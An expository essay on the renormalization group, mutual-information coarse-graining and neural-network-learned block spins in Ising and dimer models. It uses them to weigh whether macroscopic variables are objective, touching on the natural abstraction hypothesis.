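# Renormalization, machine-learned coarse-graining and the objectivity of macroscopic variables

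## Macroscopic variables and the claim that they are objective

Statistical physics describes matter at two levels. Microscopic variables describe the details, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas. A macroscopic variable, such as temperature, pressure or density, is a function that summarizes many microscopic variables. A liter of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but once the air has settled, a few macroscopic variables are enough to predict nearly everything an engineer would want to measure.

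The renormalization group (RG) is a general method for working out which few variables govern a physical system at large scales. More recently, some physicists have trained neural networks to learn such variables from raw samples. Both methods bear on the old question of whether macroscopic variables belong to the system, so that anyone who studied it carefully would arrive at them, or reflect what observers happen to measure and care about. The answer matters beyond magnets and gases, because the things people value, such as health, money and friendship, are macroscopic too.

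### The Ising model

A good small system to think with is the Ising model, which the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 as a model of a magnet and gave to his student Ernst Ising as a problem. Take a lattice, say a square grid, and put on each site $i$ a spin $s_i$ that is either $+1$ ("up") or $-1$ ("down"). The energy of a configuration $s$ is

$$E(s) = -J\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle} s_i s_j, \qquad J>0,$$

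where the sum runs over pairs of nearest neighbors. A pair that agrees contributes $-J$ and a pair that disagrees contributes $+J$, so agreement lowers the energy. At temperature $T$ (in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1) the configuration has probability

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-E(s)/T},$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At low temperature, configurations with most spins aligned carry almost all the probability. At high temperature every configuration is about as likely as every other, and a picture of the lattice looks like television static.

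The best-known macroscopic variable of this system is the magnetization, the average spin:

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i .$$

It throws away an enormous amount. A grid of 128 by 128 has 16,384 spins and about $10^{4932}$ configurations, while $m$ can take only 16,385 values. Still, on a large two-dimensional grid $m$ tells the two phases of the magnet apart. Below a critical temperature of $2J/\ln(1+\sqrt2)$, about $2.27J$, most spins share a sign and $m$ sits well away from zero; above it, $m$ stays close to zero. Physicists call a variable that does this an order parameter. (There is a wrinkle. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so on a finite grid the long-run average of $m$ is exactly zero at any temperature above zero. The order is real all the same, because a large cold lattice practically never crosses from mostly up to mostly down.)

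The energy function is written in terms of pairs of neighboring spins, not $m$. Many other summaries of the spins are possible, such as the number of disagreeing pairs, the average spin in one corner, or a checkerboard sum in which alternate sites count with opposite signs. The checkerboard sum has little use in this model. But if the sign of $J$ is changed so that neighbors have lower energy when they disagree, the checkerboard sum becomes the order parameter on the square grid, while the plain magnetization stays near zero. Which summary is useful therefore seems to depend on the magnet. Making this precise requires a definition of "summary" and a measure of how much information a summary retains.

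### Coarse-graining, entropy and mutual information

A coarse-graining is a rule that replaces many microscopic variables with fewer new ones. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, write the rule as a conditional probability distribution $P(X'\mid X)$, which gives the probability of each value of the new variables $X'$ once the old variables $X$ have their values. Summing over the old variables then gives the statistics of the coarse-grained system:

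$$P(X') = \sum_{X} P(X'\mid X)\,P(X).$$

A deterministic rule is the special case in which every conditional probability is 0 or 1.

On a lattice, physicists usually divide the system into equal blocks and apply the same rule to each. For blocks of 2 by 2 spins, decimation keeps one spin, say the upper left, and discards the other three. The majority rule gives the block the sign that most of its spins have. If the spins split two against two, a coin flip can decide the sign, which is one reason to let the rule be random. A rule can meet the definition without being a good one. Lenggenhager and colleagues note that a useful rule should at least respect the system's symmetries, but that this is not enough in practice.

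Information theory offers a way to compare rules. The entropy of a random variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

The unit is the bit (natural logarithms give nats instead). A spin that is equally likely to be up or down has an entropy of 1 bit; a spin that points up 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy

$$H(Y\mid X) = -\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2 P(y\mid x)$$

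is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who has learned $X$. Mutual information is the amount by which learning $X$ reduced it:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

It is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. It therefore detects every kind of statistical dependence, while an ordinary correlation coefficient detects only linear dependence.

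Two limits apply to any summary $X'$ that someone computes from $X$ alone:

$$I(X';Y)\le H(X'), \qquad I(X';Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

A one-bit summary holds at most one bit about anything, and coarse-graining can lose information about $Y$ but never add any.

A toy case shows how this ranks the two block rules. Suppose a distant spin $D$ is up or down with equal probability, and each of the four spins in a block agrees with $D$ with probability 0.9, independently of the other three once the value of $D$ is given. (Distant spins in a real Ising magnet rarely behave this simply.) The whole block then carries 0.92 bits about $D$. The majority spin carries 0.82 bits and the decimated spin 0.53, so the majority rule is better for predicting $D$. For predicting the block's upper-left spin, the ranking reverses even though the probabilities are the same, because decimation keeps the full bit while the majority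 spin carries only 0.54.

### Three things "objective" can mean

The dispute over whether macroscopic variables are objective is nearly as old as statistical mechanics. *Coarse grains*, an article on the foundations of the subject, illustrates the worry with simple examples. One observer blurs positions over a millionth of a meter, while another with better equipment blurs them over a hundredth of that. One groups all carbon atoms together, while another separates carbon-12 from carbon-14. Each ends up with different macroscopic variables for the same sample, and the difference seems to come from the observers rather than the sample.

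*What Is a Macrostate?*, by Shalizi and Moore, argues against both purely subjective and purely objective accounts of macroscopic variables. If entropy only measured somebody's ignorance of the molecules, they observe, an ice cube would melt because that person had become ignorant enough of it, which is absurd. But if the system alone determined its macroscopic variables, they argue, everyone would have to use the same level of description, whereas physicists successfully describe the same fluid with a few bulk totals or with densities that vary from place to place. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) puts the burden of proof on those who believe in an objective line between micro and macro.

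Part of the trouble is that "objective" covers at least three different claims.

A macroscopic variable may be objective relative to a question. Once somebody chooses what the summary should be informative about, the system's probabilities determine which summary is best. In the toy block, the values 0.82 and 0.53 do not depend on anyone's opinion, but somebody had to choose to ask about $D$. The information bottleneck, a compression method, works the same way. Its user names a "relevance" variable in advance, as *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) stresses, and the method then looks for the summary that best trades brevity against information about that variable.

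In Shalizi and Moore's account, observers start with the quantities they can measure and care about. If the present values of those quantities do not predict their future as well as their full history would, the observers add variables until the present values are enough. Once the observers have chosen the starting quantities, the dynamics determine a unique coarsest set of states at which this process can stop.

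According to *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014), the macroscopic variables of a system are those through which it interacts with something outside it, which need not be a person. A cup of tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules. A box of air can be coupled to its surroundings in different ways. Each coupling gives it different macroscopic variables and a different thermodynamics, and each description is objectively correct for its own interaction.

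A second claim is that the variable does not depend on the method used to find it. Shalizi and Moore point out that, for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume sorts the microscopic states into exactly the same classes as measuring temperature and entropy. A neural network's learned features, however, may depend on its architecture and the details of its training. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, give this as a reason why it is often unclear how such features relate to the standard objects of physics. Agreement between methods does not show that a variable is independent of the question asked, since two methods may agree because both are used to answer the same question.

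The most ambitious claim is that a variable can be objective because the system itself singles it out, without anyone first choosing which questions matter. The clearest example comes from *The Plan − 2025 Update*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025), which considers molecules bouncing around in a box. Every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the velocities, so the observer's information about the initial state soon becomes useless, except for information about quantities that collisions conserve. What remains is the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. Wentworth argues that this holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence alike, and calls it "a property of the physical gas". On his account, the same three numbers are the right summary for every question about the gas's later motion, whereas different questions about the toy block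 favored different summaries.

This suggests testing the ambitious claim by varying the questions and seeing whether the answer changes. *Natural Abstraction*, a post on convergent preferences over information, sets up a version of this test with decision-makers. Each can pass only limited information about the world through a bottleneck before acting, and the question is when decision-makers with different goals would choose to keep the same information.

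### The argument

The case for taking macroscopic variables to be objective, in its modern form, runs as follows.

1. A system's own statistics settle which variables matter at large scales.
2. A procedure without prior knowledge of the system finds those variables.
3. Different reasonable procedures agree on them.
4. So these variables belong to the system and not to the observer.
5. The variables of biology and social life are of the same sort.

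Premises (1) to (3) are meant to support (4), and (5) extends the result beyond physics. The physicists who supply most of the evidence for the early premises do not argue for (5).

Premise (1) depends on a choice of what a block's summary should be informative about. Instead of having a person make this choice, physicists can use the distant part of the same system. The appeal, as Gordon and colleagues put it, is that "the system itself defines relevance". They also write in the same paper that relevant features of any data have meaning only relative to the task at hand. The two remarks are compatible if being informative about the distant part of the system counts as a task. Much of the dispute is about whether the variables are then objective relative to a question or objective without one.

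The evidence for (2) begins with *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017), in which Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a network on simulated configurations without giving it the energy function. The network's objective was to make its summary of a small block as informative as possible about the block's surroundings. On Ising samples with 2 by 2 blocks, its single output unit came to weight all four spins equally, which means it tracked the block's magnetization. Koch-Janusz and Ringel describe the algorithm as working "without any prior knowledge about the system".

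For (3), the most striking agreement is between two theories that developed separately, one of data compression and one of phase transitions. Both have a notion of "relevant" variables, and Gordon and colleagues derived an equivalence between the two notions for a broad class of physical systems. They checked it numerically on the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, where compression again retains the magnetization.

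The step to (4) is an interpretation of these results. Koch-Janusz and Ringel make a moderate version of it when they call the representations that well-designed algorithms discover "a clear reflection of the underlying structure of the physical system". Wentworth makes the strong version for the gas. The strength of (4) depends on what "objective" means. A variable could belong to the system in the sense that anyone who asks about large distances will find it, or in the sense that its status doesn't depend on anyone asking about them.

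That difference becomes important for (5). Most physicists are happy to start from the question of what matters at large scales when they study a magnet. For a heart, a currency or a friendship, either another question has to replace that one or the variables have to be identifiable without one. Most people who defend (5) do so as part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many different kinds of mind will converge on the same high-level concepts.

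De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a set temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model of the world that may contain no atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. If the variables that goals refer to belong to the world and not to one model of it, a goal still has something to refer to in the new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for the conditions under which a variable in one agent's model is guaranteed to have a translation in another's.

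## What "relevant" means in the renormalization group

The premise that a system's own statistics determine which variables matter at large scales relies on a technical sense of "relevant". Suppose someone changes a magnet slightly, by warming it or by adding a weak interaction between second neighbors. In RG theory, the change is relevant if its effect grows as one describes the magnet at larger and larger scales, and irrelevant if its effect shrinks. Whether the effect grows or shrinks can be calculated, most easily for a chain of spins.

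### One step on a chain

Take Ising spins in a row, each interacting only with its two neighbors. The probabilities depend on $J$ and $T$ only through the ratio $K=J/T$, the coupling, and a configuration has probability proportional to $e^{K(s_1s_2+s_2s_3+\cdots)}$. One RG step goes like this:

1. Choose the blocks and a coarse-graining rule. Here the blocks are pairs and the rule is decimation, which keeps the odd-numbered spins.
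2. Sum the probabilities over the spins that the rule discards.
3. Double the unit of length, so that the surviving spins again sit one unit apart.
4. Find the coupling $K'$ that would give the surviving spins these same probabilities.

(A majority vote would come to much the same thing. Two spins tie whenever they disagree, and if the left spin breaks every tie, the vote reduces to decimation, as MIT's lecture notes on statistical mechanics point out.)

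The discarded spin $s_2$ enters only through the factor $e^{Ks_2(s_1+s_3)}$. Adding up its two values gives $2\cosh 2K$ when $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and $2$ when they disagree. A direct coupling $K'$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$ reproduces that ratio if $e^{2K'}=\cosh 2K$, which is the same as

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2 .$$

Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, conclude that repeated squaring drives $\tanh K$ to zero because it is below 1. In a chain that starts at $K=1$, $K$ falls to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11.

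Spins $r$ sites apart have a correlation of $(\tanh K)^r$, and discarding the spins between them doesn't change it. But after three steps, spins that were eight sites apart are neighbors, and their correlation is only $0.76^8$, or 0.11. The chain now looks like a much hotter one, and after more steps its spins look nearly independent. The step leaves only two couplings unchanged, $K=0$ (infinite temperature) and $K=\infty$ (zero temperature). Repeating it moves every coupling in between toward zero, so a one-dimensional Ising magnet has no ordered phase at any temperature above zero.

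### Block spins in two dimensions

In 1966 Leo Kadanoff applied this kind of reasoning to the two-dimensional magnet near its critical temperature. Correlations there extend much farther than the width of a small block of spins, so the spins in a block mostly act together. He proposed treating each block as one big spin that interacts with neighboring blocks much as the original spins did. Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a general theory in the early 1970s.

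Step 4 is harder on a square grid. Suppose we sum out every other spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each discarded spin has four neighbors, and the sum over it takes three different values, depending on whether those neighbors split four to none, three to one or two to two. A single pair coupling cannot match all three, so the University of Mississippi lecture notes *ising model 2* (2014) add a coupling between second neighbors and another among four spins at once. If the magnet starts at its critical coupling of 0.441, one step produces a nearest-neighbor coupling of 0.275, a second-neighbor coupling of 0.137 and a four-spin coupling of −0.036. Each further step generates more couplings, without end.

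So the RG step has to act on the list of all possible couplings, $\mathbf K=(K_1,K_2,\dots)$. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, a review that Kadanoff co-wrote, put it as

$$\mathbf K' = \mathcal R(\mathbf K).$$

Each list of couplings is one theory, and repeating the step moves a theory along a path through the space of theories. That motion is the RG flow. (The transformations are not a group in the mathematician's sense, because nobody can undo a coarse-graining. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Renormalization group analysis* calls them a semigroup.)

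A fixed point is a theory $\mathbf K^*$ with $\mathcal R(\mathbf K^*)=\mathbf K^*$. The correlation length, roughly the distance over which spins influence one another, halves in lattice units whenever the unit of length doubles. At a fixed point it must also stay the same, so it is either zero or infinite. The fixed point with infinite correlation length and nontrivial correlations describes the magnet at its critical temperature.

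### Growth and shrinkage near the fixed point

Close to $\mathbf K^*$ the flow is approximately linear. The matrix of derivatives $\partial K'_i/\partial K_j$ gives the effect of a small change in each coupling on every coupling after one step. Its eigenvectors are the combinations of couplings that a step simply multiplies by a factor. Two steps that each enlarge the unit of length by $b$ must have the same effect as one step that enlarges it by $b^2$, so this factor must be a power of $b$, written $b^y$. A perturbation with $y>0$ is relevant and one with $y<0$ is irrelevant.

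For the two-dimensional Ising model the exponents are known exactly. *High-precision estimate of g4 in the 2D Ising model* gives $y=1$ for a deviation from the critical temperature and $y=15/8$ for a magnetic field, which favors up spins over down spins. The square grid also perturbs the fixed point slightly, because it has preferred directions and the fixed point has none. *Irrelevant operators in the two-dimensional Ising model* reports $y=-2$ for that perturbation. With $b=2$:

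| Perturbation | $y$ | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 15/8 | 3.7 times larger | about 440,000 times larger |
| Temperature deviation | 1 | 2 times larger | about 1,000 times larger |
| Preferred directions of the square grid | −2 | 4 times smaller | about a million times smaller |

(On a triangular grid, which is closer to being round, the last exponent is −4 and the perturbation shrinks sixteenfold per step.)

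The exponent $y$ has a second meaning, which matters more for the question of macroscopic variables. Every perturbation multiplies some local quantity, summed over the lattice. A magnetic field multiplies the spin at each site, and a temperature deviation multiplies the energy of each bond. At the fixed point, the correlation between two copies of a local quantity a distance $r$ apart falls off as $r^{-2x}$, where $x$ is its scaling dimension. Enlarging the unit of length by $b$ weakens the quantity by a factor $b^{-x}$, while each new site now stands for $b^d$ old ones in $d$ dimensions. The coupling therefore changes by $b^{d-x}$, and

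$$y = d - x .$$

Efrati and colleagues call a quantity relevant when $x$ is less than $d$, which means that its correlations fade slowly with distance. Spin correlations in the critical two-dimensional magnet fall off as $r^{-1/4}$, so the spin has $x=1/8$, the lowest value in the model. The energy has $x=1$. *Tensor renormalization group approach to critical phenomena via symmetry-twisted partition functions* (2026) uses this value to obtain the standard result that the correlation length doubles when the distance to the critical temperature is halved.

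### Universality

One magnet might have interactions only between nearest neighbors, while another also has weak interactions between second neighbors. When both are at their critical temperatures in zero field, they differ only along irrelevant directions. These differences shrink with every renormalization step, so both magnets flow to the same fixed point and show the same large-scale behavior. For instance, the magnetization of both grows as $(T_c-T)^{1/8}$ just below the critical temperature. This is universality, and it extends to systems that aren't magnets. Efrati and colleagues note that the two-dimensional Ising model describes a two-dimensional liquid equally well, with dense and sparse regions in place of up and down spins. In *Renormalization for Philosophers*, Butterfield and Bouatta (2014) identify universality with multiple realizability, the philosophers' term for one property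 with many physical bases.

The number of relevant directions is also the number of parameters an experimenter must tune to reach the critical point. These are temperature and magnetic field for a magnet, and temperature and pressure for a fluid.

Irrelevant perturbations can still have large effects that people care about. The critical temperature is 2.27$J$ on a square grid and 3.64$J$ on a triangular one, so an engineer choosing between them for a magnet that must stay magnetized at 3$J$ needs the triangular grid. RG theory classifies such differences as irrelevant because they do not alter the pattern of behavior around the critical point, even though they change the temperature at which it occurs.

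### What depends on the rule

A physicist carrying out an RG step chooses the blocks, the rule for the new spins and the units for measuring them. If the classification of perturbations depended on those choices, it would be hard to call it a property of the magnet.

Much of what counts as relevant does not depend on the scheme. *Essential renormalisation group* (2021) recounts the physicist Franz Wegner's distinction between perturbations that make a physical difference, whose exponents are the same under every scheme, and redundant ones, whose exponents depend entirely on the scheme. *Fundamentals of the Exact Renormalization Group* (2010) explains that the exponents of redundant perturbations vary because a local change of variables can undo these perturbations. If the spins can take any real value, for example, measuring them in units 1% larger changes only the numbers in the energy function.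 According to *Multi-Criticality and RG Topology in the Charge-Kondo-Breakdown Scenario in the Cuprates* (2026), a change of scheme also cannot turn a truly unstable fixed point into a stable one. The number of relevant physical directions is therefore a property of the critical system.

The location of the fixed point depends on the renormalization rule. Two slightly different rules have fixed points at different couplings, connected by a line of theories that differ only in redundant ways. *Properties of Renormalization Group Transformations* describes starting at the first rule's fixed point and applying the second rule, which moves the theory along that line at a rate with no physical meaning. The physicist also chooses the block variable. The average of a block's spins, the sign of their majority and the spin in one corner are different functions, but on the critical magnet the correlations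 of all three should fall off as $r^{-1/4}$.

All this holds for rules that reach the critical fixed point, but some natural-looking rules never do. Decimation works perfectly on the chain but fails on the square grid. Arz (2026), in *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations*, starts exactly at the critical temperature and repeatedly keeps every second spin in each direction. After $n$ steps, spins $r$ units apart have a correlation of about $(2^n r)^{-1/4}$. The exponent is right at every step, but the correlation between neighbors drops by 16% each time. In the limit the spins are independent, so the critical magnet ends up at the infinite-temperature fixed point.

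Decimation cannot make up for the loss of correlation, because a decimated spin is always $+1$ or $-1$. If the new spins could take any size, multiplying them by $2^{1/8}$ at each step would hold the correlations steady. The chain does not have this problem because its spins at zero temperature are perfectly correlated at every distance, so no correlation is lost.

Voting rules can amplify agreement within a block, but even these rules must be chosen carefully. Arz studies all the rules for 2 by 2 blocks that treat up and down alike, respect the block's symmetries, never make an up block spin less likely when more of the spins are up, and copy the block when it is unanimous. These conditions leave one free parameter, $\alpha$, the probability that a block split three to one takes the minority value. Majority rule has $\alpha=0$, while copying a randomly chosen spin has $\alpha=1/4$.

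For $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1/4, Arz proved that magnets hotter than the critical temperature flow to complete randomness and colder ones to complete order, as physicists expect. For $\alpha$ strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, every magnet above zero temperature flows to randomness, including those deep in the ordered phase. For example, if 60% of independent spins point up, one step with $\alpha=0.1$ raises the share to 62.9%, while one step with $\alpha=0.4$ lowers it to 57.1%, and further steps with $\alpha=0.4$ eliminate the majority. For $\alpha$ below 1/4, the limit at the critical temperature was still an open question in September 2026.

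Every rule in Arz's family looks reasonable, yet some of them erase the magnet's order, which weakens the premise that different reasonable procedures agree. Physicists count a rule as good partly because it reproduces phases they already know about. Exact solutions and experiments provide independent evidence of those phases, so the reasoning is not viciously circular, but the agreement is still among rules that physicists have selected. Lenggenhager and colleagues conclude that no single transformation works for every system, which is one motive for learning the rule from data.

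### When the new theory does not exist

Step 4 has a deeper problem, because reading off new couplings assumes that some energy function produces the new spins' probabilities. In *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992) proved that such a function may not exist on an infinite lattice, even if interactions can have any range and involve any number of spins, so long as their total strength at each site is finite.

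Decimation on the square grid, which keeps every second spin in each direction, shows how this can happen. If the kept spins are held in a checkerboard pattern of ups and downs, their pulls on a discarded spin between two of them cancel. The discarded spins then behave like a magnet in zero field, which orders if it is cold enough. Kept spins very far away can determine whether it orders up or down, and this order carries their influence to a kept spin at the center, even when every kept spin in between is unchanged. No energy function whose interactions die away with distance allows that. *Introduction to (generalized) Gibbs measures* (2007) gives a temperature below which the proof applies, which works out to about 58% of the critical temperature.

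Decimation drops some spins and keeps the rest, but van Enter and colleagues found the same failure at low temperature for methods that combine spins, namely averages over blocks of even width and a majority vote in 7-by-7 blocks. They could not prove it for majority votes in 2-by-2 or 3-by-3 blocks, though they thought the obstacle was technical. A follow-up, *Pathological Behavior of Renormalization-Group Maps at High Fields*, added cases in strong magnetic fields and, for a model whose spins have many possible states, above the transition temperature.

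The same 1992 work also showed that the new couplings, where they exist, are unique and vary continuously with the old ones. This ruled out a rival picture in which the flow jumps at a phase boundary. Most of the known failures occur at low temperature, whereas universality concerns critical points. Arz (2026), in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, judges that the failures do not so far rule out the expected behavior at critical points, though whether the map is well defined there remains open. Arz proposes building the theory from sequences of finite lattices, where an energy function always exists as long as every configuration has nonzero probability.

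Another method rewrites the magnet as a network of tensors (arrays of numbers) and coarse-grains the network. Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov (2025) used it in *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance* to prove that Ising magnets with $K$ up to 0.12 flow to the infinite-temperature fixed point. The critical coupling is 0.44, and they still aimed to construct the critical fixed point rigorously.

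These failures are a smaller problem for the objectivity of macroscopic variables than they might seem, because the block spins and their probabilities exist in every case. Only their description by well-behaved couplings breaks down. The failures do weaken the claim that RG theory has proved universality. The exact exponents of the two-dimensional Ising model come from solutions specific to that model. For lattice models like this one, the general explanation of why other systems should share those exponents still rests largely on non-rigorous arguments, though it has excellent experimental support.

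### Couplings, variables and ordinary matter

"Relevant" applies in the first place to couplings, and a coupling is not a macroscopic variable. A magnetic field is a parameter of the probability distribution, the same for every configuration. The magnetization varies from one configuration to the next. Efrati and colleagues write a theory near the fixed point as

$$-\beta H = -\beta H^* + \sum_\alpha h_\alpha S^\alpha ,$$

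where $\beta$ is $1/T$, $H$ is the energy function, $H^*$ is its form at the fixed point, each $h_\alpha$ is a small coupling and each $S^\alpha$ is the quantity it multiplies. The field goes with the total magnetization and the temperature deviation with the total energy. In zero field the relevant coupling $h$ vanishes, yet the magnetization is still the order parameter.

The scaling dimension connects the two. It belongs to the local quantity and fixes the exponent of the coupling, so a ranking of perturbations is also a ranking of variables by how far their correlations reach. What the critical magnet determines is therefore a little looser than a formula for the best variable. It determines that the leading variable changes sign when every spin flips and that its correlations fall off as $r^{-1/4}$. Many functions of a block meet that description. (Step 3, the change of the unit of length,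 is what makes reach the standard of comparison, and whether it presupposes an interest in large distances is disputed.)

Away from the critical point, the ranking matters only over a limited range of scales. If a magnet starts 1% away from its critical temperature, each step doubles that deviation. After about seven steps, when a block is roughly a hundred spins wide, the flow has left the neighborhood of the critical fixed point and heads for either the high-temperature or the low-temperature fixed point. *Rotations, Negative Eigenvalues, and Newton Method in Tensor Network Renormalization Group* (2024) describes the low-temperature fixed point as two copies of the high-temperature one. Above the critical temperature, no information remains at large scales because distant blocks are independent, whereas one bit remains below it, for whether the magnet points up or down.

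Most matter is in this position. A glass of water is far from its critical point, and its density fluctuations are correlated over only a few molecules. Yet temperature and density are the textbook examples of macroscopic variables, so relevance at a critical fixed point can't be what makes them macroscopic.

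## Learning a coarse-graining by maximizing mutual information

Koch-Janusz and Ringel choose the coarse-graining rule that maximizes the mutual information between a block's summary and the distant part of the same system, a quantity they call real-space mutual information (RSMI).

### The algorithm

1. Draw samples. A standard simulation generates configurations with the right probabilities (5,000 at each temperature for the Ising model). The simulation uses the energy function, but the networks receive only the configurations.
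2. Divide each sample into a block, an environment and a buffer. The block might be 2 by 2 spins. The buffer is a shell around it that the calculation leaves out, and the environment lies beyond the buffer.
3. Model the statistics with two restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. Training adjusts the connections until the network generates data like the samples. One RBM learns the joint probabilities of block and environment, and the other learns those of the block alone.
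4. Define the summary. A third network gives the probability that the block's new spin $h$ points up when the old spins are $v_1, v_2, \dots$:

$$P(h=\text{up}\mid v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i \lambda_i v_i)}} .$$

5. Train the third network. Small changes to $b$ and the weights $\lambda_i$ raise an estimate of $I(h;E)$, the mutual information between the new spin and the environment $E$. The two RBMs supply the probabilities that this estimate needs.
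6. Apply the trained rule to every block, which halves the width of the lattice, and start again from step 2 with fresh training.

The set of weights $\lambda_i$ is called a filter. Large equal weights give the majority rule, with ties broken by a coin flip, and a single large weight gives decimation. The search therefore covers both textbook rules and a continuum of others.

To save computing time, Koch-Janusz and Ringel kept the block, buffer and environment inside a window three times as wide as the block. For a 2 by 2 block, the window is 6 by 6 sites, so the "distant" environment began only a site or two from the block. Each iteration doubles that distance, measured in the original lattice spacings.

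### What the buffer does

Spins just outside a block share a lot of information with it for purely local reasons. Two spins show how quickly this information fades. If each is up half the time and their correlation is $r$, they agree with probability $(1+r)/2$, and the definition of mutual information gives

$$I=\tfrac12\big[(1+r)\ln(1+r)+(1-r)\ln(1-r)\big]\ \text{nats}.$$

Take an Ising chain with $\tanh K=0.8$ and an environment on one side of the block. The last spin of the block and the first spin of the environment then share the following:

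| Spins in the buffer | Distance | Correlation | Shared information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

If the block also had a binary property whose correlation with the environment stayed at 0.5 at every distance, that property would always share 0.13 nats with the environment. With two spins in the buffer, the block's last spin would be the better summary, because it would share 0.14 nats. With three, the long-range property would be better. A wide buffer therefore favors quantities whose correlations fade slowly, which is also what a low scaling dimension means.

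On the chain, the link to RG is closer, because summing over the buffer spins is the same calculation as decimation. The sum leaves the block and environment joined by a weaker coupling $K_m$, given by $\tanh K_m=(\tanh K)^m$, where $m$ is the distance between them. Widening the buffer has much the same effect as doing more RG steps first.

### Block spins and electric fields

For 2 by 2 blocks of Ising spins, the network learned equal weights, which reproduce Kadanoff's block spin. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel allowed four output units instead of one, each unit tracked a different spin, as it should when no information has to be discarded. For 4 by 4 and 6 by 6 blocks, the weights instead concentrated on the spins along the block's edge. Those spins interact directly with the outside, so a one-bit summary based on them retains more information about it. The edge average differs from the block's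 magnetization but should have the same scaling dimension.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel then iterated the procedure for up to four steps, starting from lattices of 128 by 128 spins. To follow the flow, they estimated the effective temperature of each coarse-grained lattice without using known formulas for the Ising model. They recorded how the learned mutual information varied with temperature at the first step, then used that curve to infer the temperature at later steps. Lattices that started above the critical temperature got hotter with each step, and lattices that started below it got colder. The starting temperature that separated the two cases gave an estimate of the critical temperature accurate to within 1%.

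The speed at which the lattices move apart gives the exponent $\nu$ in the correlation length, which grows as $|T-T_c|^{-\nu}$ near the critical temperature $T_c$. The exact value of $\nu$ is 1, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel obtained $1.0\pm0.15$. Other numerical methods are far more precise, but this result matters because it came from raw samples, using a rule that nobody had written down in advance.

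The dimer model is a harder test than the magnet, for which any physicist would have guessed block spins. Dimers are links placed on the edges of a square grid so that every site belongs to exactly one of them, and every such arrangement is equally likely. The variables that matter at large distances do not look like dimers. If we color the sites like a chessboard and read each dimer as an arrow from its black end to its white end, the average arrow over a region behaves like an electric field. This field is strong in a brickwork pattern, where all the arrows point the same way, but vanishes in columns of side-by-side dimers, where the arrows alternate and cancel.

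With 8 by 8 blocks and two output units, one trained filter measured the vertical field and the other measured the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. Theorists had derived the field by a chain of mathematical mappings, none of which was used in the training. As a decoy, Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added extra spins in tightly coupled pairs, with no connection to the dimers or to other pairs. The pairs make a conspicuous regular pattern, but the filters gave them almost no weight.

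### Why reproducing the data is a different task

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, had already claimed a much broader connection between neural networks and RG. Carrasquilla (2020), in *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter*, calls their paper "very influential". They considered deep networks built by stacking RBMs, where each RBM learns only to reproduce the statistics of its input. They compared these networks with an RG scheme of Kadanoff's, in which a function $T(v,h)$ couples the old spins $v$ to new spins $h$. With the temperature absorbed into the energy function $H$, summing over the old spins gives the new energy function $H'$:

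$$e^{-H'(h)}=\sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)} .$$

An RBM has its own energy function, $\mathcal E(v,h)$. Setting $T=H-\mathcal E$ turns the right-hand side into $\sum_v e^{-\mathcal E(v,h)}$, so the RBM's hidden units have exactly the same statistics as the new spins.

Mehta and Schwab backed this up with an experiment. They trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on Ising samples slightly above the critical temperature. Units in the higher layers came to depend on compact patches of the lattice that grew from layer to layer, much as in block-spin RG. The architecture did not impose this locality, though a penalty on the weights encouraged each unit to have few connections.

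The algebra is correct, but it shows much less than the title suggests, because one can define a suitable $T$ for any RBM, whatever it has learned. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, gave a counterexample in which the old and new spins each have the right probabilities, but the two sets are independent. This satisfies the equations that the mapping relies on, yet the new spins carry no information about the old ones. Mehta and Schwab's derivation also shows that when an RBM reproduces the data perfectly, $e^T$ is the conditional probability of $h$ given $v$. Any conditional probability is formally a coarse-graining, and the mapping does not distinguish good ones from bad ones.

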